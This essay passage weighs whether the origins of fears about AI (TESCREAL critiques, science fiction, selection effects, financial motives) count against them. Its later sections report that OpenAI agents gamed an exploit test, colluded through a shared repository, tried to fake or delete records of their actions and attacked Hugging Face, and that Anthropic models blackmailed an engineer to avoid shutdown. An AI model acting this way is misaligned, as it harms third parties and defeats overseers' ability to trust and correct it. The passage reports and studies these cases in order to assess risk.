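### Brennan, Sennesh and Hughes

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan first concedes that the acronym helps confused outsiders see what two opposing sides have in common. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, but they share assumptions that an outsider would find strange: that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very odd, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where a medieval peasant would notice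 that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech.

If the same Silicon Valley background produced both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, we can't infer from someone's having it whether AI will kill everyone, or even whether that person thinks it will. Torres accepts the factual part of this argument, and told the Truthdig audience that "doomers" and "accelerationists" imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AGI will kill everybody.

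Brennan's point is weaker against beliefs that the two men share. Both expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is close to the third premise. Their agreement is less persuasive than it would be if they had reached this view separately, so a skeptic can reasonably ask for support from outside the subculture.

Brennan also objects that Torres treats the seven movements as one ideology, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. In an FAQ about the acronym, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a "TESCREAList". An effective altruist who cares only about global poverty or animal welfare, for example, is not one. This narrows the group, which answers part of the complaint about guilt by association, but it doesn't explain why an argument about AI should lose credibility when someone inside the group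 makes it.

Brennan first describes the dispute as factual, since people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. Later, Brennan writes that Torres and the TESCREALists disagree only about what utopia should look like. These can't both be the whole dispute. The first answer is right about existential risk, where the question is what AI systems will do. The second fits Torres's complaint that tech leaders are steering humanity toward a future most people never chose. That complaint would still be serious if AI were perfectly controllable.

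Brennan has a stronger case about extremism. Torres fears that people who expect paradise will think any means justified, and left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent. Brennan replies that the activities Torres objects to, such as fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, are what every social movement does. Torres also criticizes Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break a ban on AI development. Brennan doesn't see how anyone could enforce Torres's own moratorium without a threat of force. This is a good objection about enforcement, but it doesn't settle whether longtermists' reasoning could lead to worse things later. The essay doesn't address the eugenics charge, which Brennan discussed separately on a blog.

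The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy by name. According to the post, Torres's argument is that because an early transhumanist favored eugenics and some transhumanists influenced other movements, those movements are tainted too. The post compares this to calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one. It also notes that effective altruism's founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, aren't eugenicists.

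This works against anyone who uses the ancestry to discredit the movements' factual claims. The post quotes the writer Dave Troy, who comes close to doing so. He said in the *Washington Spectator* that arguments about dangerous AI originate in science fiction and that no empirical evidence supports the fears. Only the remark about evidence gives a reason for doubt. The post's author responds that instrumental convergence, the idea behind the second premise, shows that nearly any goal would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, but that premise doesn't lead to extinction without the others.

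Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), calling the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. Both defend a left-wing futurism, and on Bungacast (2025) they discussed what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. Their politics are a counterexample to any claim that transhumanism commits people to the outlook of tech billionaires.

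"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, though, because Gebru and Torres describe connections that anyone can look up, without needing a secret plan to explain them. The Logic reported, for example, that Open Philanthropy was a significant donor to both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, two of the best-known groups warning about AI. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI. Such connections are a reason not to count each organization's warning as separate evidence, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong.

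### Yoshua Bengio

People who came to fear AI from outside the subculture are the best test of whether the fear is a product of it. Yoshua Bengio is one of the best known. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on the methods behind today's AI, and for years he did not campaign about existential risk. In May 2023 he wrote about how "rogue AI" might arise. Gebru responded on Twitter that Bengio had decided "to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", and mentioned that he cited Bostrom.

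She told the Truthdig audience that Bengio "was not in that bundle" before. She had known him for a long time, and his brother, her former manager, held the opposite view. She said Bengio then talked to Max Tegmark and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode", which was why she thought of the belief as a secular religion.

Suppose the theory is that only members of the subculture believe in existential risk from AI. An outsider who comes to believe in it should count against the theory. But if coming to believe in it makes a person a member, no outsider can ever be a counterexample. The theory is then true by definition and doesn't explain why people believe. According to Torres's FAQ, a person can call herself an effective altruist and remain outside the group if she ignores AGI. Gebru put Bengio inside the group once he warned about AI. In these two cases, concern about AI seems to decide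 who belongs.

The critics' best answer is that they judge membership by more than the belief, since newcomers also adopt the subculture's concepts, cite its books and sign its letters. Bengio cited Bostrom and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, so on this account the idea spread to him from people in the bundle. This claim is testable, because it would be weakened if many researchers had reached the same worry without reading Bostrom or talking to anyone like Tegmark. But critics would have to say in advance how much contact counts, because almost everyone in AI research now knows somebody who has read Bostrom. Gebru's account of Geoffrey Hinton shows how loose the standard can become. She says he had not been in the bundle either, but that his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI.

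Even if the idea did spread this way, Bengio may have judged it well. At least part of the evidence here is his own. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate forum that the most advanced language model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten, and he began his case with how fast systems had improved since then. Judging that progress is closer to his field than judging whether it leads to catastrophe, which his prize can't settle.

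The theory also predicts that converts will adopt other views in the bundle. If those include treating present harms as trivial, Bengio should have started doing that. But his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* disputes the idea that concern for present harms competes with concern for catastrophic risk. It asks for regulation that covers all of AI's harms, with human rights at its core, and counts severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe. Bengio may be mistaken about how the two concerns fit together in practice, where attention and money are limited, but he doesn't hold the view that Gebru and Torres find most objectionable in longtermism.

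Torres moved in the opposite direction, and it would be just as wrong to dismiss their criticism as the bitterness of a former member. Torres gave Gebru three reasons for leaving longtermism: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding its philosophical arguments weaker than they had hoped, and learning about violent utopian movements. These reasons concern what people should value or how they should pursue it, and they give no grounds for thinking that people could control a superintelligent system. That may be why Torres could leave the movement and still want a moratorium.

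### Chiang, Alexander and the Horgan interview

A psychological version of the argument traces the fear of AI to how people in the subculture think, rather than to the subculture's history. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI sounded like a technology company, which pursues growth single-mindedly and crushes whatever is in the way. In his view, executives assume that a superintelligence would behave as they do, so their fear of AI is really a fear of the capitalism they practice.

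The main objection is that people can worry about computers because of what computers might do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, put it in the title of his 2018 reply, *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Chiang's explanation also fits the history poorly, because two early warnings came from people who were not Silicon Valley executives. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. His former colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines, and warned that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

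Chiang's comparison may even support the case for AI risk. Companies consist of people, answer to courts and depend on customers, yet they still sometimes do great harm in pursuit of a number such as quarterly profit. That is a reason to expect trouble from an AI system that pursues a badly chosen goal with fewer restraints.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar challenge in a 2016 interview with *Scientific American*. The science journalist John Horgan had called the singularity an escapist fantasy that distracts people from war, inequality and climate change, and asked Yudkowsky why this view was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalyzing people. He then said the facts would depend on how much each improvement an AI system makes to itself helps it improve further. If each improvement allows another *k* times as large, and *k* stays above 1 for long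 enough, the improvements keep growing and the system may become superintelligent. If *k* is below 1, the improvements shrink, and at one half they add up to only twice the first one.

The value of *k* depends on algorithms and hardware, not on whether the people discussing it fear death. Yudkowsky was right about that, but in 2016 nobody could measure *k*, so anyone with a confident opinion was relying on judgment. Horgan could fairly ask whether a wish for escape had affected that judgment. The answer could at most have given him a reason to trust some forecasters less, and would not have helped him estimate *k*.

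### Becker's *More Everything Forever*

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, traces Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space to transhumanism, Russian Cosmism and the wish to escape death. He also argues on technical grounds that many of the plans won't work, because Mars has toxic soil and too much radiation for people to live there comfortably, exponential trends like the one in computer chips run into physical limits, and intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing.

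The strength of the technical objections doesn't depend on Cosmism, and each has to be judged on its own. The objection about Mars is a good reason to doubt Musk's plans for a city there, but has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The objection about exponential growth counts against forecasts in which progress never slows down. The third premise doesn't depend on such forecasts, since growth could stop at a physical limit far above human ability.

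Becker's doubts about intelligence are the most relevant, because they challenge the idea that a system would improve at everything simply by becoming "smarter". Someone who accepts them can still worry about a system that surpasses people at several separate skills, such as programming, persuasion and scientific research. To answer that worry, Becker would have to show that machines can't get far enough ahead in those skills to escape human control, or that they would have no reason to try.

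## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Tracing the fear of AI to novels, religion or a subculture is not in itself a reason to think AI is safe, but some origins do count against a belief. Klement worked out which ones by asking how often the process behind a belief gets things right.

### Klement's three kinds of process

A reliable process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Klement's example is someone with good eyesight looking at a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away. One can soundly argue from the origin of that person's belief that it is probably true.

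An unreliable process, such as wishful thinking or tossing a coin, is no guide to the truth. If someone believes that AI will kill everyone only because they find the idea thrilling, their belief is no evidence about whether it will.

An anti-reliable process produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, so if a belief came from one, that is a reason to think it false. Klement found few real-life examples. One is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Another is trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life. Trusting a vague prediction, such as that a new love will enter your life, is unreliable but not anti-reliable, because many different events would fulfill it.

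Fiction can look anti-reliable for the same reason the astrologer does. A novel in which a particular machine becomes self-aware in a particular year and launches missiles is almost certainly wrong as a forecast because it is so detailed. The same forecast would be about as improbable if an engineer had guessed it. The four premises of the case for AI risk are much less specific, so novels' poor record as forecasts is little reason to think the premises are false.

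### Explaining why experts worry

People often don't know where a belief came from and have to guess. Klement calls one kind of argument that relies on such a guess "self-referential abduction". It starts from the fact that people believe something and concludes that the belief is true, because its truth best explains why they hold it. For example, someone in 2002 might be sure that the next summer Olympics will be in Athens without remembering why. She knows that she doesn't pick up such beliefs at random, so she infers that she probably read it in a newspaper and that it is probably true.

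If someone cites the origin of a belief as evidence for it, a rival account of that origin is a fair reply. Klement imagines someone arguing that the story of Jesus is true because its truth explains why so many people have accepted it. A skeptic can answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains their belief better. If the skeptic is right, this argument for Christianity fails, though Christianity may still be true.

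People often defend the claim that AI poses an existential risk by pointing to the experts who worry about it. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that answers common objections, cites the concern of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as part of its case. The unstated reasoning is that such people probably wouldn't be worried unless there were something to worry about. Another post, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, accepts that the experts are sincere but suggests that a general sense of foreboding partly explains their worry.

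This kind of reply is legitimate, but the post is a weak example of it. The post calls the experts' position unreasonable before explaining it, and foreboding alone doesn't explain why Bengio started to campaign about the danger only after decades in the field. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that leading scientists have compared the danger to nuclear war while other experts remain skeptical. Defenders who say that some experts worry because the danger is real also have to explain why others don't.

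Explaining where a belief came from doesn't answer someone who cites a mechanism or an experiment to support it. Klement gives the example of a mathematician who has proved a surprising theorem. She might reassure herself that she rarely makes mistakes, and a colleague could fairly point out that she was tired and under pressure to publish. But the proof contains no claim about her, and the colleague can fault it only by finding a bad step. Similarly, the argument that a system can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off contains no claim about its proponents.

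### Debunking arguments in philosophy

Philosophers call an argument that undermines a belief by explaining it a debunking argument. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds them in debates about subjects as different as color, mathematics and religion. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives their basic form:

1. Something explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That thing is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth.
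3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

The conclusion of a debunking argument is that a belief is unsupported, and Kahane stresses that such an argument can't show the belief to be false. Beliefs on both sides of a dispute may also be open to debunking.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no objection to relativity. A critic has to show that the belief doesn't also depend on something that tracks the truth. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx got his views on alienation from a painful skin disease. Even if he did, he might have later found good reasons for them and kept them for those reasons. Similarly, a researcher who first feared AI because of a film and later studied the technical arguments might now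 fear it because of those arguments.

The researcher might also have accepted those arguments only because they protected a belief she already had. Moynihan concedes that old religious hopes can distort thinking about AI, which is a reason to check for this.

Kahane thinks that a belief's origin matters most when people have run out of reasons and are relying on intuition. His subject is ethics, but something similar happens in forecasting. People can give reasons for each of the four premises, but getting from them to a probability such as 10% or 90% depends heavily on judgment. A good explanation of where that judgment came from therefore gives more reason to doubt the probability than the premises.

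### An illustrative calculation

Probability theory shows how much a belief should change when someone debunks part of its support. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that a certain community is alarmed. She thinks the chance of such alarm would be 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by this ratio:

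new odds = (1 / 9) × 4 = 4 / 9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

A critic now convinces her that the community grew up on stories about killer machines and would be equally alarmed whether or not the danger was real. The ratio falls to 1, and her estimate returns to 10% rather than dropping to zero, because alarm that carries no information about the danger isn't evidence of safety. If she then learns of independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, her odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%, whatever the community's origins.

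| What she concludes about the evidence | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is informative (0.8 against 0.2) | 4 | 31% |
| The stories explain much of the alarm (0.8 against 0.6) | 1.33 | 13% |
| The community would be equally alarmed either way | 1 | 10% |
| Alarm is likelier if there is no danger (0.4 against 0.8) | 0.5 | 5% |
| The alarm is uninformative, but there is independent evidence | 1 × 5 | 36% |

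Most real origin stories probably belong in the second row, since they explain only some of the alarm. Her estimate would fall below 10% only if the community were anti-reliable, as in the fourth row.

If she got her original 10% from the same community, the critic has given her a reason to reconsider that figure too. And if the community is alarmed because of the independent evidence, multiplying by both ratios would count that evidence twice.

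### Yudkowsky's rule

In his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks why it should ever be a mistake to judge a belief by what produced it. After all, we trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because we know how its program chooses moves, not because we can check the move ourselves. He answers, much as Reichenbach did, that the original cause of a belief is different from all the support it has now. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who commented on the essay, suggested the name "genetic heuristic" for using origins correctly, as a rule of thumb.

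One of the essay's examples of the fallacy is the argument that flight is a religious idea, so the Wright brothers must be liars. Religious people had imagined flying, but anyone who doubted the brothers could go and watch their airplane. Yudkowsky thought that clear-cut evidence made the source of an idea irrelevant, as it did with Kekulé's dream. Without such evidence, he wrote, people do need to consider sources, and should give more credit to experts in fields that have earned respect and distrust people with bad motives who can offer only their own authority.

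Yudkowsky advised anyone who loses trust in a source to reconsider everything they learned from it, without automatically believing the opposite. This advice applies to people who learned about AI risk from him and later came to doubt his judgment.

Nobody has clear-cut evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, so by Yudkowsky's rule the sources of the idea matter to some extent. The sources matter less for the parts of the case that people can now observe.

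### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI later invited two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

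Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared software repository, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fake or delete the records of their actions. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

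This is good evidence for the first premise, that people find it hard to specify what they want, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill but the agents pursued a passing score. It also supports part of the second premise, since the ordinary goal of passing a test led the agents to seek access they hadn't been given and to try to hide what they had done.

A critic could object that the investigators came from organizations that already worried about AI. Other reasons for caution are that METR, though unpaid, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, that OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and that the investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. The motive for the attack is especially open to question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the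 aim as stealing solutions to the test. But readers don't have to trust METR to accept that the attack happened, because OpenAI reported it too, and a company has little to gain from inventing such a story about its own product.

The incident doesn't prove most of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. METR found no sign that the agents were trying to kill anyone or take over. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so it isn't an example of a system people couldn't stop. It is still a matter of judgment whether AI will far surpass people and whether people could still correct it then, and critics can reasonably ask what shaped that judgment.

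### Failed doomsday predictions

Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the apocalypse. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For 200 predictions that all failed, the estimated chance that the next one comes true is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

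Someone who starts from 0.5% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 22 to reach even 10%. This is a legitimate argument from origins because it judges the process of doomsday prediction by its results. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes too far in saying that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could convince a person who started there that a danger was real.

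The 0.5% figure depends on whether warnings about AI belong on a list whose entries are mostly religious. *Memetic Judo #1* proposes comparing AI instead with warnings that many relevant experts supported, and names overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. It counts the overpopulation warning as false and the other three as real dangers that people have at least partly averted. But this second list is short, comes from memory, and consists mostly of warnings about something less than extinction. It's also hard to know what would have happened if people had ignored the warnings. The four cases are a good reason to reject 0.5% as the obvious starting point, but they don't establish a much higher one.

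A record of failed predictions is weaker evidence when the predictions are of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Every extinction prediction that people can look back on has therefore failed, however dangerous the past was. This problem doesn't apply to predictions of a collapse that leaves survivors, since they could record that the prediction was correct.

### Selection effects

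People who find the case for AI risk absurd will usually work on something else, while those who find it convincing may spend a career on it. After some years, most of the specialists will be people whom the arguments persuaded, whether or not the arguments were good.

Kahane describes a similar suspicion about philosophers. Most of them think that people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect pleasure, and that this refusal refutes the view that only pleasure matters. The philosopher Tim Mulgan pointed out that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of those become philosophers.

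Selection weakens the testimony of AI safety specialists, and it can also mislead people who judge the arguments for themselves. If one side has spent years answering objections and the other has lost interest, the first side's arguments will look better than they should. The imbalance is probably smaller now that AI is a large industry and many capable people have reason to argue that it is safe.

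Surveys of AI researchers in general are less vulnerable to this objection, since most AI researchers did not enter the field because of its dangers. AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe outcomes in three ways in 2023 and got a median answer of 5% or 10% each time, according to its *FAQ*. But people also choose whether to answer a survey. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant compared citing a survey on AI risk to citing philosophers of religion as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. The participant suspected a milder version of the problem in an AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of about 17%. Selection could also lower the estimates, since people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to help build it.

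### Financial motives

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed heavily discounting any argument from a group that will make money if it persuades people. A financial interest can distort research even when nobody lies. The commenter imagined a drug company's scientist who honestly shows that a new drug doesn't cause a certain side effect, but who never looked for others because the company wanted to prove the drug safe.

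This is a good reason to want independent tests, but the commenter went too far in saying that no evidence from a biased source can be trusted. Other people can repeat the scientist's experiment and look for the side effects she missed.

The same test applies to both sides. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, the investor's assurance is no evidence that it is. The same is true of warnings from a safety organization that would predict disaster in any case because it depends on frightened donors. Executives who warn about their own products are harder to judge. They may gain from regulation, as Andreessen argued, but their warnings may also scare off customers and attract lawsuits. A critic who attributes the warnings to greed has to show that the executives expect to gain overall.

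Motives other than money matter too. In an Anthropic experiment, AI models in a fictional workplace blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real. This motive is a good reason to suspect that Anthropic chose an unusually dramatic scenario, and to ask how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but it doesn't change what the models did in the experiment.

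### Stories that models learn from

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on. They treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as they expected an AI in that story to behave. Kutasov and colleagues think these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

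They then trained models on new stories about AI systems that behaved well. The models misbehaved less, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can improve a model's behavior, but it leaves open whether older stories caused the blackmail, because the researchers never trained a model without them.

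Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered the figure to 31%. Adding documents about AI behaving badly instead raised it to 51%, and adding documents about AI behaving well lowered it to 9%.

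The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training, but the harm from the added bad examples did not. The researchers had removed news and research about AI along with the fiction, so they can't say how much of the difference was due to stories. Some of it may have been due to warnings from people who worry about AI risk.

Models are trained on a lot of fiction. According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), about a third of the roughly 170,000 books that Meta used to train its LLaMA model were fiction. Stories may not need to be about AI to affect a model's behavior. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) included training a model on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the model's assistant took on traits of those characters.

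In Klement's examples of reliable processes, a fact causes a belief, as when a cat on a mat causes someone to believe that it is there. With AI risk, the belief may help to cause the fact, because people wrote that machines would turn against them and AI systems were then trained on that writing. To the extent that this happens, the idea's origin in science fiction is a reason to take the danger more seriously, and it also suggests a partial remedy.

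Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. They also don't expect better stories to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat.
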